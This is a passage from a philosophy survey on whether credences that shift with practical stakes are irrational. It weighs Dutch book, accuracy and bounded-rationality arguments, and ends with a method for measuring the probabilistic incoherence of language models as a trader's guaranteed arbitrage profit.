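Schroeder constructs a similar book for the Hannah with the mortgage. On Friday afternoon, she still has to choose between waiting in line and coming back on Saturday, so a mistake could be costly. Once the bank closes, she no longer has that choice, and her credence that it will open on Saturday rises, say from 0.6 to 0.8. Before closing time, she pays $0.40 for a bet that returns $1 if the bank stays shut on Saturday. Afterwards, she pays $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if it opens. She has paid $1.20 in total and will get back $1 whether or not the bank opens.

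The book that Beddor bases on Greco's paper starts from something you know. You have just seen your colleague Constance walk into the office. You think that if she is in, there is a 50 per cent chance that she parked on Main Street, and that if she isn't in, she didn't park there. A bookie offers you an even bet of $1 that she parked on Main Street, which you accept as fair. He then offers you a penny if she is in the office, in exchange for your life if she isn't. You decline, but you are no longer certain that she is in. The bet on her parking now looks unfavourable, so you gratefully pay him a penny to cancel it. You have lost the penny and own no bets. (If your credence that she is in falls to q, the parking bet has an expected value of q − 1 dollars. It is worth a penny to escape once q is below 0.99.)

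Constant credences are not always enough to prevent a loss of this kind. Schroeder imagines Sam, who is riding a Ferris wheel and has a constant credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. At the top, where a fall would kill her, she doesn't believe outright that it would hold, and she pays 2 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it wouldn't. At the bottom she does believe it. If that belief affects her choices independently of her credence, she will pay 99 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the belt would hold, and the two bets together will lose her a penny either way. Someone who thinks that only credences guide action can deny that Sam would accept both bets, because a credence of 0.98 would make her pay at most 98 cents for the second.

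Schroeder does allow stable stakes to influence all-or-nothing belief. You may need unusually strong evidence to believe that you have no penicillin allergy, since a mistake could harm you whenever you need an antibiotic. Those stakes stay high, so a trader has little opportunity to exploit the belief.

### Conditions for the book

The trader's profit from Hannah depends on four conditions:

1. Her evidence about p is the same when she buys both tickets.
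2. Both tickets are about the same claim.
3. The trader can bring about the change in her credence.
4. Her lowered credence lasts until he next offers her a small bet.

Hannah's evidence may well change. A trader who sells a $5,000 ticket for $4,000 will lose $1,000 if p is true, so she might reasonably wonder what he knows. Gao cites several writers who argue that extremely large bets almost inevitably affect the bettor's evidence. The trader could try to prevent this by making it obvious that he offers everyone the same ticket whether or not p is true. Beddor thinks the higher stakes would take away some of Hannah's evidence even then.

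The claim also has to stay the same, which is easy to overlook when people bet on a sentence. Suppose Hannah buys a ticket on "the bank will be open," taking it to mean only that the doors will be open. When more is at stake, she takes it to mean that the bank will accept deposits, and she buys a ticket against it in that sense. If the doors open but the counters stay closed, both tickets win and she collects $10. The trader can avoid this by writing the exact payout conditions on the tickets.

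The trader's control over her credence matters less than it may seem. In Schroeder's example, the bank's closing time causes the change, and a trader only needs to know that time. If he can't be sure that the change will happen, he can add a side bet, as he did with the teacher's phone call, though this reduces his guaranteed profit. Trying to cause the change himself is also risky. If the large offer leaves Hannah's credence at 0.8, she will regard $4,000 as a fair price and may buy the ticket, and he will lose $1,000 on it if p is true.

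### Whether Hannah's lower credence would last

Gao assumes without argument that Hannah's credence is still 0.6 when the trader goes back to $5 tickets. But it fell because she was considering a $4,000 bet. Once she has turned that bet down, the most she can lose on the next ticket is $2. If her credence depends on the stakes of her current decision, it should return to 0.8. The ticket against p is then worth only $1 to her, so she refuses to pay $2 for it. She keeps the ticket she bought for $4, which will earn her $1 if p is true and lose her $4 if it is false, so the trader has no guaranteed profit.

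Hannah loses because her credence falls when the stakes rise but doesn't recover when they fall. An agent whose credence also recovers when the stakes of a bet fall avoids this Dutch book.

Hannah's credence may not recover, for psychological reasons. Gao describes the effect of stakes on confidence as automatic, and suggests that it can work through feelings such as anxiety, which might outlast the offer. Schroeder mentions what the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls "seizing and freezing", in which people who form a belief in one situation keep it in another where other people wouldn't form it. If Hannah froze at 0.6, the book would work. But she might equally have frozen at 0.8 before she heard about the large ticket, and then the trader would have nothing to exploit. In either case, her credence would depend on what had happened to her earlier as well as on the present stakes, so it would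 be hard to blame any loss on stake-sensitivity alone.

The trader could instead leave the $4,000 offer open while he sells her the small ticket. If her whole situation determines a single credence in p, it will still be 0.6 and she will buy. If she has a different credence for each decision, she can use 0.6 for the large ticket and 0.8 for the small one. Greco's position in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* seems to permit this. He suggests that someone can believe a claim for most purposes without believing it for the purpose of betting her life against a penny. He also suspects that people are vulnerable to some exploitation that constant credences would rule out.

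Schroeder's example meets the condition more easily, because the mortgage is at stake all Friday afternoon and a $1 bet with a trader does not change that. Likewise, the teacher is still competing for the trip if someone offers her a small bet during the quiz. So it is easier to make a book against someone whose credence depends on her circumstances than against someone whose credence depends only on the size of each bet.

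### What Armendt claims

Armendt's reply to Schick relies on constant betting rates, but he doesn't argue that rationality requires credences to stay the same when the stakes change. He points out that the usual accounts of both all-or-nothing belief and degrees of belief assume this invariance, and he explores what giving it up would mean. The stakes he has in mind depend on whether the belief is true, unlike those in Pascal's wager, where the reward is for having the belief. He doesn't conclude that beliefs should vary with such stakes.

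The assumption also affects how the ordinary Dutch book theorem applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the stake at $1 in its proof and says that the trader's recipes are easy to adapt to other stakes. That is true if the agent offers the same odds at every stake, but otherwise a trader who mixes bets of different sizes has to check which odds she will accept for each.

Suppose that, at a single time, Hannah has credence 0.8 in p for a $5 bet and 0.6 for a $5,000 bet. A trader might sell her 1,000 $5 tickets on p for $4 each and one $5,000 ticket against p for $2,000. She would pay $6,000 in total and get back $5,000 whether or not p is true. But the scheme works only if she keeps treating each $5 ticket as a small bet after she has bought hundreds of them, so the trader is again relying on the package principle. If she takes her total stake into account, her credence falls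 as she buys more, and she will refuse to pay $4 long before the thousandth ticket.

Hannah's book and this one also assume that a single number determines both her buying price and her selling price. *Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* describes a model of stake-sensitive belief without this assumption. For each size of bet, the agent has separate buying and selling prices, and the gap between them widens when her evidence is less valuable relative to the stake.

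For example, Hannah might buy or sell a bet on p at 0.80 per unit when little is at stake, but buy only at 0.60 and sell only at 0.90 when a lot is at stake. She is still cautious enough to reject the $4,000 ticket. But a bet against p is now worth at most 0.10 per unit to her, or $0.50 for a $5 ticket, so she won't pay $2 for one. A trader who deals only in bets on a single claim can guarantee a profit from her only if one of her buying prices exceeds one of her selling prices, and none does. The drawback is that, at high stakes, she no longer has a credence in the sense of a single fair price. Each price in Armendt's set, by contrast, is a fair price in some context.

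### Caution without a change in credence

Schroeder also argues that rational agents don't need to lower their credences to be careful. Suppose waiting in line is as bad for Hannah as losing $10, and her credence that the bank will open on Saturday is 0.8. If missing the deposit would cost her $5, going home has an expected cost of $1, so she should go home. If it would cost her $1,000, going home has an expected cost of $200, so she should wait, even though her credence is still 0.8.

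If her credence also fell to 0.6, the stakes would affect her decision twice. With $40 at stake, going home has an expected cost of $8 at credence 0.8 and $16 at credence 0.6. She would wait in line to avoid a risk that isn't worth avoiding at her ordinary credence. Someone who can do the calculation therefore has a good reason not to change her credence. This reason is less persuasive for people who can't, and Gao thinks they may do better by relying on their natural caution.

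Schroeder's other objection is that Hannah knows on Friday afternoon that her credence will rise when the bank closes. He thinks that if the higher credence will be rational then, it is irrational for her to be less confident now, unless she expects to forget something or have some other lapse. Defenders of stake-sensitive credences can't answer by comparing her to someone who expects to take LSQ, because they think her later credence will be rational.

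He can still ask why rational credences at different stakes should agree. We usually defer to our future opinions because we expect to know more, and Hannah won't know any more about Saturday's opening hours once the bank has closed. Schroeder's principle is plausible if nothing but evidence should affect credence, but the two sides disagree about whether that is so.

### Accuracy in two contexts

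There is also an argument for stake-invariance that doesn't need a trader. It uses squared error, as the accuracy argument for the probability axioms does, but adds up the errors of one credence in two contexts. Hannah's credences in p were 0.8 and 0.6. If she had credence 0.7 in both contexts, her total error would be lower whether or not p is true:

| What happens | Squared error of 0.8 and 0.6 | Squared error of 0.7 and 0.7 |
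| --- | --- | --- |
| p is true | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| p is false | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

For any two credences a and b, replacing both with their average reduces the total error by (a − b)²/2, which here is 0.02.

Some constant credence is more accurate than Hannah's varying ones even if, as one might object, accuracy matters more when the stakes are high. Suppose that her high-stakes error gets a weight of 0.9 and her low-stakes error a weight of 0.1. The weighted average of her credences is then 0.62. If she has that credence in both contexts, her weighted error falls from 0.148 to 0.1444 if p is true, and from 0.388 to 0.3844 if p is false. With weights w and 1 − w on credences a and b, the reduction is w(1 − w)(a − b)², which is positive whenever the credences differ and both contexts have some weight. Changing the weights only changes which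 constant credence is more accurate than hers.

Gao cites work by Briggs and Pettigrew and by Nielsen, who argue that violating conditionalization exposes an agent to a sure loss of accuracy. Gao isn't convinced that stake-sensitive credences must violate conditionalization, since the calculation might include features of the context as well as the evidence.

The calculation for Hannah depends on the measure of error. If we added the distances from the truth without squaring them, both pairs would score 0.6 if p is true and 1.4 if it is false. But someone with credence 0.8 would then expect to do best by moving to 1, which is a reason to use squared error, since it avoids this problem.

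The calculation also assumes that the weights don't depend on whether p is true. Suppose that, in the high-stakes context, an error counts 8/3 times as much if p is false. This might be appropriate if Hannah could lose her home by being confident in p when it is false. Her credences of 0.8 and 0.6 then score 1.60 if p is false, while 0.7 in both contexts scores about 1.80, and no other pair does better than hers both if p is true and if p is false. But with these weights, someone who thinks p has a probability of 0.8 should choose 0.6 in the high-stakes context, just as the casino's customer should pay 1/3 for a bet on a fair coin. A defender of stake-invariance can therefore say that Hannah's credence is 0.8 in both contexts and that 0.6 is only a cautious number to act on.

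Even with fixed weights, we need a reason to add Hannah's errors together. The husband and wife have credences of 0.9 and 0.7 in rain, so their total error is 0.10 if it rains and 1.30 if it doesn't. If both had credence 0.8, the total would be lower in both cases, at 0.08 and 1.28. But we wouldn't conclude that either of them is irrational.

Unlike the couple, Hannah can plan for both contexts herself. If she has credence 0.8 when she makes the plan and expects to learn nothing relevant, she expects a total error of 0.32 from keeping 0.8 in both contexts and 0.36 from letting it fall to 0.6 in one. By her own estimate, she should plan to keep it constant. But if she made the plan when the stakes were high and her credence was 0.6, then by the same reasoning she should plan to have credence 0.6 in both contexts.

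## The case that credences can rationally vary with context

The arguments for stake-invariance assume that Hannah's 0.8 and 0.6 answer the same question on the same evidence. Roger Clarke denies that they answer the same question, because he thinks a credence is always relative to the possibilities a person takes seriously at the time. Beddor denies that the evidence stays the same when the stakes rise. Gao grants that an ideally rational agent's credences wouldn't change with the stakes, but thinks people are better off because theirs do.

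### Credence among the possibilities taken seriously

Most people would say they are certain of where they parked their car, yet hardly anyone would stake her life on it to win a penny. If being certain of something means being willing to bet on it at any odds, people are certain of almost nothing. Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that the offer of the bet changes the person's credence. With her life at stake, she starts to take seriously possibilities she had been ignoring, such as a thief having taken the car. Her refusal is therefore evidence of her credence after the offer, but little evidence of her credence before it. Kauss (2021), in *Context-sensitivity and the Preface Paradox for credence*, finds this argument convincing.

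In Clarke's model, a context is the set of possibilities that an agent takes seriously. The agent has global credences, which cover every possibility, and her credences within a context are her global credences conditional on that set. Suppose she has just seen her colleague Constance walk into the office, and wonders whether Constance parked on Main Street. She may consider this in a narrow context, which excludes the possibility that she mistook someone else for Constance, or in a wide context that includes it.

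| Possibility | Global credence | Narrow context | Wide context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the office, parked on Main Street | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| In the office, parked elsewhere | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Not in the office | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Her credence that Constance is in the office is 1 in the narrow context and 0.9 in the wide one. Her credence in Main Street is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5 in the narrow context and 0.45 in the wide one. She can give up her certainty that Constance is in, which she couldn't do if conditionalizing were the only way to change a credence. The ignored possibility keeps its 0.10 in her global credences, and she can start to consider it again at any time.

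Clarke can keep the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms as long as all the bets fall within one context. The agent's credences obey the axioms in both contexts, and he couldn't defend her if they didn't. But he has to reject the inference from a sure loss to irrationality when the context changes between the bets. Suppose she buys a bet on Main Street for 0.50 in the narrow context and sells it back for 0.45 in the wide one. She loses 0.05 whatever happens, but on Clarke's view neither price was a mistake. Lewis's Dutch book argument against people who plan not to conditionalize still shows irrationality if the context stays the same. If an agent takes the same possibilities seriously in the evening and the morning but still ignores the barometer, a change of context can't justify her doing so.

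Even within the narrow context, the agent is exposed to a possible loss that the axioms don't rule out. She assigns no value to a bet that pays 1 if Constance isn't in the office, so she should be willing to give one away. She then owes 1 if Constance is out and nothing if Constance is in. She can lose but can't gain, though this isn't a Dutch book because she doesn't lose in every case. Clarke can reply that asking her for such a bet will probably make her think about whether Constance is really there, and she will then want 0.10 for it. That reply depends on her noticing what the request implies.

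### Which shifts the model allows

Clarke's model limits how credences can change with context. Let g be an agent's global credences, and let v and w be two possibilities she takes seriously in a context C. Her credences in them in C are g(v)/g(C) and g(w)/g(C). The ratio of these is g(v)/g(w), because g(C) cancels. So if her global credences stay the same when the context changes, the odds between any two possibilities she takes seriously in both contexts stay the same too.

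In the example, the odds between Main Street and elsewhere are even in both contexts. Suppose instead that, in the wide context, she had credences of 0.30 for Main Street, 0.60 for elsewhere and 0.10 for the remaining possibility. She would think it twice as likely that Constance parked elsewhere as on Main Street, although she has learned nothing about parking. The model does not justify that shift.

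The teacher with the toadstools passes the test if we treat Ramsey's earlier discussion of frequencies, which she began to wonder about on the phone, as a separate possibility. If her only possibilities are "last section" and "somewhere else", her odds change from 9:1 to 7:3, which is inconsistent with the model. Suppose instead that she was considering only the last section and one rival place when she spoke to the student, and that her global credences in the last section, the rival place and the earlier discussion are in the ratio 63:7:20. Her credence in the last section is then 63/70, or 0.9, with the student and 63/90, or 0.7, on the phone. The odds between the last section and the rival place are 9:1 in both contexts.

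One could check whether this happened by offering her a bet on "last section" that is refunded if the example turns out to be in the earlier discussion. If it did, the bet's fair price should be 0.90 in both contexts. Without such a check, the fixed-odds rule is easy to satisfy, because someone defending a shift can usually invent a new possibility that accounts for it.

The model also limits how far a credence can move. Let k be the total credence an agent gives to the newly considered possibilities in the wide context. Her new credence in a claim is (1 − k) times her old credence, plus k times her credence in the claim given that one of the new possibilities is true. So the credence can't move by more than k, and a trader who buys from her in one context and sells back to her in the other can't gain more than k per unit. For Constance, k is 0.10, and she lost 0.05 on the Main Street bet.

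This limit makes Clarke's defence less attractive for large shifts. For Hannah's credence to fall from 0.8 to 0.6, k has to be at least 0.25, so she must have been ignoring possibilities that get at least a quarter of her confidence once she considers them. For the teacher, the figure is at least two ninths. It may be sensible to ignore a remote chance of having misidentified a colleague, but a one-in-four chance is not remote. The defence works best for someone whose credence drops slightly below certainty when a mistake would be disastrous.

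### Certainty, error and small sets of possibilities

Kauss raises a difficulty for Clarke's claim that people are certain of many ordinary things. Suppose someone is certain of each of a hundred such things in a single context. The probability axioms then require her to be certain that all hundred are true. But she has been wrong before when she felt just as sure, which is some evidence that at least one of the hundred is false. It seems irrational for her to ignore this evidence, but she seems unable to allow for it without becoming incoherent.

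Clarke could reply that when the agent thinks about her past mistakes, the context changes. She then takes more possibilities seriously and is no longer certain of all hundred things, so she never has the conflicting credences together. This reply is modelled on Clarke's own treatment of the corresponding puzzle about belief, but Kauss argues that it doesn't work as it stands. The difficulty matters because it concerns coherence within a context, which Clarke wants to preserve.

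Greco's later view is similar to Clarke's. As Huang quotes him, people don't have "fully domain-general representations" that guide them in every situation, and which possibilities they treat as live depends on the task. Greco had earlier used a Dutch book against views on which credences vary with the stakes, but he came to accept the resulting irrationality as an integral part of belief. Aaron Norby (2015) draws on psychology to argue that people assign credences "on the spot" to the few possibilities that come to mind. If he is right, people may have no stable global credences to keep the odds between live possibilities fixed. Norby's account may describe people better than Clarke's, but it does less to defend their changes of credence.

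Considering only a few possibilities can save time. *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations* (Huang 2022) compares several strategies for forming beliefs by simulating doctors diagnosing a disease from among 5 to 15 possibilities. The doctor gets one test result at each of up to 100 time steps, while the patients' risk of death rises. She treats them as soon as she believes a diagnosis. The right treatment lowers the risk, while a wrong one raises it. Her score is the expected number of survivors.

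On the harder problems, doctors who considered only the four most likely diseases, and acted once their credence in one passed 0.9, did considerably better than doctors who considered every disease. They sometimes excluded the true disease but made up for it by deciding faster. Doctors who had to reach credence 1 among a handful of diseases, the standard for belief on Clarke's and Greco's account, did worst at every level of stakes and difficulty. They ran out of time before settling on a diagnosis in 75 per cent of trials. Huang points out that these test results rarely rule out a disease completely, and that such doctors might do better with other kinds of evidence. They might also do better if they could stop considering unlikely diseases, as Clarke's agents do.

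Gao (2021), in *Credal sensitivism*, objects to the same account's claim that belief is credence 1. People can apparently believe something while giving a little credence to ways in which it could be false, and they believe some things more strongly than others. These objections are compatible with the view that credence depends on context, which Gao also accepts.

### Losing evidence when the stakes rise

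Beddor's defence relies on the series of bets in which a bookie's life-or-death offer leads an agent to pay a penny to cancel an even $1 bet that Constance parked on Main Street. With the credences in the table, the Main Street bet has an expected value of zero before the offer and 0.45 × $1 − 0.55 × $1, or −$0.10, afterwards, so a penny is then a good price for cancelling it.

In Beddor's comparison case, the bookie gives the agent a sip of water from the Lethe, the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth, instead of making a life-or-death offer. She forgets whether she saw Constance arrive, so she again thinks the Main Street bet is a bad one and pays a penny to escape it. She has accepted a Dutch book, but each of her choices was reasonable given what she remembered at the time.

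Beddor concludes that a diachronic book shows irrationality only if the agent's evidence stays the same across the bets, and calls this the Restricted Dutch Book Principle. Christensen had already denied that diachronic books prove irrationality in general, but Beddor's principle allows that some of them do. If the stakes case involves a loss of evidence, as the Lethe case does, the principle gives no reason to call the agent irrational.

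The condition is a little too strict for anyone who wants to keep Lewis's argument. His agent learns overnight whether the barometer has fallen, so her evidence changes, and under the condition her loss would not show that she is irrational. A defender of Lewis could instead require only that the agent lose no evidence between the bets. This version would treat Beddor's two cases in the same way and would still count against someone who ignores the barometer.

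Beddor considers ways to distinguish the stakes case from the Lethe case. The agent in the stakes case can foresee her loss, but a person can also know beforehand that she will accept a losing series of bets if she forgets something between them. Greco and Rubin both suggest that the fault is a failure to conditionalize, and that the loss is only a symptom. Beddor answers that forgetting also violates conditionalization, and nobody thinks it irrational. On this view, whatever rule we adopt for evidence lost through forgetting should also apply to evidence lost through higher stakes.

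The remaining difference seems more important. After the life-or-death offer, the agent still remembers seeing Constance, and she might say she is fairly confident of it but wouldn't bet her life on it. After drinking from the Lethe, she has no such memory. Beddor therefore changes the case so that the water only makes the memory fade. She still has some information about Constance's arrival but is less confident in it, and cancelling the bet is still reasonable.

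### Whether higher stakes remove evidence

Even the faded memory differs from the stakes case, where the agent may lose evidence but loses no information. Suppose that before each change she writes herself a note that she saw Constance walk in and got a good look at her. If the Lethe water has erased or weakened her memory, the note gives her useful information and should restore some of her confidence. After the bookie's offer, the note gives her no new information, because she still remembers everything in it.

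Beddor can accept this, because on his view evidence is more than stored information. The argument for that view has three steps. People's evidence includes many ordinary facts, such as that Constance is in the office. If something is part of a person's evidence, she can rationally take it for granted when she decides what to do. But whether she can take such a fact for granted depends on the stakes, since she shouldn't bet her life on Constance being in the office. So what her evidence includes also depends on the stakes.

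An opponent can explain the same behaviour with constant evidence. Suppose the agent always allows a one-in-a-million chance that she mistook someone else for Constance, and that she values her life at $10 million. The life-or-death bet then has an expected cost of about $10 and an expected gain of a penny, so she declines it. The same doubt lowers the value of the Main Street bet by only one ten-thousandth of a cent, so she won't pay a penny to get out of it, and the bookie can't make a book against her.

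A drawback of this account is that it implies the agent was never quite certain that Constance was in. If we say the same about every ordinary fact, hardly anything we see or remember has probability 1. Many philosophers accept that consequence, though Kauss reports Isaac Levi's objection that it recommends neurosis instead of rationality. But a doubt of one in a million needn't make anyone neurotic if she can ignore it in everyday calculations, where it makes no practical difference.

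So the principle doesn't decide the dispute, and both sides could accept it. If seeing Constance made it part of the agent's evidence that Constance was in, and the life-or-death offer then removed it, the Dutch book doesn't show that the agent is irrational. If the evidence was only ever a clear view of someone who looked like Constance, it stayed the same throughout and the book counts against the agent. Calling the drop in the agent's credence a loss of evidence therefore assumes one side of the dispute. Beddor's argument still works against critics who reject stake-dependent evidence because of the Dutch book, since they have to assume that the evidence stayed the same before the book can count against the agent. But it gives no independent reason to think that the evidence changed.

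### Sensitivity as a help to limited agents

On Gao's account, people's credences move towards 0.5 when the stakes are high or it is easy to check, and towards 0 or 1 when the matter is urgent or more evidence is hard to get. Gao therefore doesn't need to show that Hannah's evidence changed or that she was considering different possibilities.

In Gao's example, you taste a free sample of a salmon sandwich and can't detect any peanuts. If the friend you are buying lunch for merely dislikes peanuts, your credence that the sandwich contains none might be 0.8. If she has a serious allergy, it might be 0.7. If she has no allergy but is about to arrive at your house, it might be 0.9.

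Gao suggests in *Credal Pragmatism* that someone whose credences vary with context can still conditionalize, with the weight of the evidence depending on the circumstances. Suppose your credence that the sandwich contained no peanuts was 0.5 before you tasted it. The taste then multiplies the odds by 4 ordinarily, by 7/3 when you are worried about the allergy, and by 9 when you are in a hurry. Your credences obey the axioms in each situation. But the odds between two possibilities change even though you consider both throughout, which Clarke's model doesn't allow. A trader could also sell you a bet for 0.90 when you are in a hurry and buy it back for 0.70 once you are worried.

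Gao accepts that exposure to a guaranteed betting loss is incompatible with ideal rationality as philosophers usually understand it. Gao defends credences that vary with context by appealing to bounded rationality, which judges ways of thinking by how well they serve agents with limited time, memory and computing power. People can't gather evidence forever, and they need some way to put more effort into important questions and stop thinking about trivial ones.

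The evidence that people's credences really do move comes mainly from psychological studies of the desire to reach a settled opinion. In a 1987 experiment by Ofra Mayseless and Arie Kruglanski, participants tried to identify 12 digits that a device flashed up very briefly. They could look at each digit as often as they liked, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every look. The experimenters told one group that clear-cut opinions go with high intelligence, to encourage quick judgments. They promised another group an attractive reward for getting all 12 digits right, and gave a neutral group no special instructions. Gao reports these averages:

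| | Encouraged to be decisive | Neutral | Rewarded for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial confidence | 50.84 | 34.78 | 27.43 |
| Number of looks | 3.24 | 5.14 | 18.28 |
| Confidence on settling | 78.03 | 57.98 | 90.80 |

The initial ratings are the best evidence for Gao, because the groups had seen the same kind of stimulus and could not yet have collected different amounts of evidence. Confidence also rose least per look in the reward group, by an average of 13.46 points between ratings, compared with 20.44 in the neutral group and 38.49 in the decisive group.

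Gao defends the use of these self-reported numbers on the grounds that sincere reports are usually a good, if fallible, guide to how confident people are. That seems fair in general, but less so for the decisive group. The experimenters had just told them that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, which gave them a reason to report high confidence whether or not they felt it. The low ratings in the reward group are harder to explain away in this way.

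Other studies found higher confidence when experimenters added distracting noise or time pressure, or made the task seem dull. Research also found that people who want a quick answer rely more on stereotypes and other shortcuts. Gao thinks that if confidence depended only on evidence, it would be hard to explain why people are more confident in less accurate judgments. Gao treats the results as provisional support, acknowledging that most of these studies are decades old and weren't designed to settle this philosophical dispute.

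### Confidence or the point at which people stop

Weatherson and some other philosophers instead think that the stakes change how much confidence a person needs before she counts as believing something, not the confidence itself. Gao argues against this view using the bottom row of the table. If pressure to be decisive lowered the required level, participants under that pressure should have settled at a lower confidence than the neutral group, but they settled about 20 points higher. In three experiments by Donna Webster (1993), participants whom she made keen to reach an answer also finished more confident than the neutral group, and those she made reluctant to settle finished least confident. In the first experiment, the averages were 10.50 for the keen group, 8.44 for the neutral group and 5.66 for the reluctant group. If cautious people needed more confidence before settling, the order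 should have been the opposite.

Lower confidence doesn't fully explain the digit experiment either. If everyone stopped looking at the same level of confidence, that level couldn't be much higher than 58, because the neutral group stopped at about 58 on average. Participants in the reward group gained about 13 points at a time, so they should have stopped at roughly 70 at most, but they went on until they reached 91. The reward seems to have made them want more confidence before they settled, as well as making them less confident at the start. Gao allows for some movement in the stopping point but prefers to explain the results by changes in credence alone where possible, because that requires only one mechanism.

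### The costs and benefits

Gao's cost-benefit argument adapts a method that Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout developed in 2005 for comparing reasoning strategies. Gao compares credences that vary with practical pressures, the way human credences usually do, to credences that respond only to evidence.

Gao grants for the sake of argument that constant credences would be more accurate in theory. In practice, people rarely know their prior credences precisely, and even those trained in probability often miscalculate. Someone who tried to follow Bayesian rules might therefore do worse than someone who relied on ordinary judgment. Keeping credences constant would also take a lot of effort, because the agent would have to notice every source of pressure, including noise and boredom, and correct for effects she may not be aware of. People's usual sensitivity to context takes no effort to learn and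 very little to use.

Against this, Gao considers how much money people with varying credences might lose. To lose money to a Dutch book, a person must bet at prices that match her credences, meet a trader who knows how those credences will change, and accept a strange series of offers. This combination is rare, so few people lose much money this way, even though their credences do vary.

More ordinary losses are also possible. Someone who is afraid of flying may overestimate the risk and buy a $10 insurance policy. Gao gives the chance of dying in a plane crash as about one in 188,364. Even if that were the risk of a single flight, the policy would have to pay nearly $1.9 million to be worth its price on average. Gao replies that the premium is small, that an uninsured disaster would be far worse, and that feeling secure has some value. But these are reasons to buy insurance even for someone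 who estimates the risk correctly, so while they suggest that overestimating the risk costs her little, they don't show that it does her any good.

Gao's investing example has a similar weakness, because fear during a recession may make people too pessimistic to buy when prices are low. Gao answers that professionals use better forecasting tools than their own hunches, and that lay investors are safer if they become more cautious as they invest more. The first point suggests that people who can estimate risks without being swayed by the stakes have good reason to do so.

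The main benefits are speed when time is short and a margin of safety when a mistake would be serious. Gao thinks these clearly outweigh the small losses and concludes that people should, all things considered, keep credences that are sensitive to practical pressures.

### More checking instead of less confidence

The comparison would be closer if Gao's constant agent didn't have to calculate everything. If your credence that the sandwich contains no peanuts is 0.8, you already think there is a one in five chance that it does. That is far too high for a guest with a serious allergy, so you can decide to read the label or buy something else without lowering your credence to 0.7. A rule such as "check again if a mistake could hurt someone" takes very little effort and doesn't change your credence. It also avoids Gao's objection that using decision theory to handle the stakes is too sophisticated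 for everyday life, because the rule requires no decision theory.

The same applies when time is short. If your guest is about to arrive and has no allergy, you can buy the sandwich with a credence of 0.8 that it contains no peanuts, since little would go wrong if you were mistaken. You can stop deliberating without raising that credence to 0.9.

Huang's simulation supports this reply. In it, some doctors required more confidence before acting when more patients were at risk. Huang points out that one could equally describe them as lowering their credences and keeping the required level constant, since they would form the same beliefs at the same time steps. So if the only question is when to act, someone who keeps her credence constant but requires more confidence before acting at high stakes can get any benefit that lowering her credence would bring.

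The simulation also shows that caution can be harmful. On difficult problems with many patients at risk, the more cautious doctors did worse than those who always acted at 0.9. Their diagnoses were more accurate, but they often ran out of time before reaching one. However, this isn't quite a fair test of Gao's examples. Raising the number of patients from one to five multiplies the benefit of a correct treatment, the harm of a wrong one and the harm of delay by the same amount, so the best time to act doesn't change. With the allergic guest, the harm of a mistake rises while the effort of reading the label stays the same. More caution is then worthwhile, although this can still mean more checking.

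The two strategies give different results when someone uses one credence for several purposes. Suppose your credence that the sandwich contains no peanuts falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because you are worried about your guest. Another shopper, who has no allergy, asks how likely it is to contain peanuts. If you answer 30 per cent, you give him a number that depends on your guest's health as well as on the taste of the sample. If you had kept your credence at 0.8 and decided to read the label, you could have told him 20 per cent and let him decide how careful to be.

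Gao could still be right about people who can't be cautious without feeling doubt. If someone checks the label only because she feels less sure, keeping her confidence constant might make her careless. The digit experiment can't show how common such people are, because the promise of a reward both lowered confidence and increased the number of looks.

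## Measuring incoherence in language models by guaranteed profit

To test Hannah for coherence, we would have to ask her about many related claims, and she could adjust her later answers to fit the earlier ones. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, can answer each question in a new conversation with no record of the others. It will state a probability for almost anything. Researchers have therefore started to treat these probabilities as prices and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by trading at them.

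### The best guaranteed profit

A trader who doubles all his bets doubles his guaranteed profit, so two profits are comparable only if the total stake is the same. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, limits it to 1. The tester chooses some events whose logical relations she knows, lists the possible cases, and asks the model for the probability of each event. Call the answers p₁ to pₙ. The trader then chooses stakes b₁ to bₙ, where the size of each stake is what the bet pays if the event happens. A positive stake means he buys the bet and a negative stake means he sells it. Let eᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in case j, and 0 if it doesn't. His profit in case j is

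b₁(e₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(e₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(eₙⱼ − pₙ)

The arbitrage profit is the largest t for which some choice of stakes with |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 earns him at least t in every case. Finding it is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a quantity under conditions that involve only weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly unless the list of cases is very long.

For the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the arbitrage profit is 0.05. The trader sells her a bet that pays 1/2 on each outcome, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50. (She lost 0.10 in the original example because the stakes added up to 2.)

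Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return will fall in one range, 0.3833 that it will fall in a second range that doesn't overlap the first, and 0.8167 that it will fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a bet on each range that pays 1/3 if the return falls in that range, and sells a bet that pays 1/3 if it falls in either.

| Where the return falls | Paid for the parts | Received for the whole | Won on the parts | Owed on the whole | Profit |
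| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In either part | 0.2611 | 0.2722 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 |
| In neither | 0.2611 | 0.2722 | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |

So he makes about 0.011 per unit staked, which is also how far the model's answers are from being coherent. They miss additivity by 0.0334, and there are three numbers to adjust, so at least one has to move by at least a third of that. Changing them to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 moves each by 0.0111 and makes them coherent, apart from rounding.

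The two quantities are always equal if we measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by the largest difference on any one event. Suppose some coherent set q is within d of the model's answers on every event. Under q, the trader's expected gain is at most d per unit staked, so it is at most d on a total stake of 1. So he makes d or less in at least one case, as in the proof of the converse theorem. His guaranteed profit therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest coherent set.

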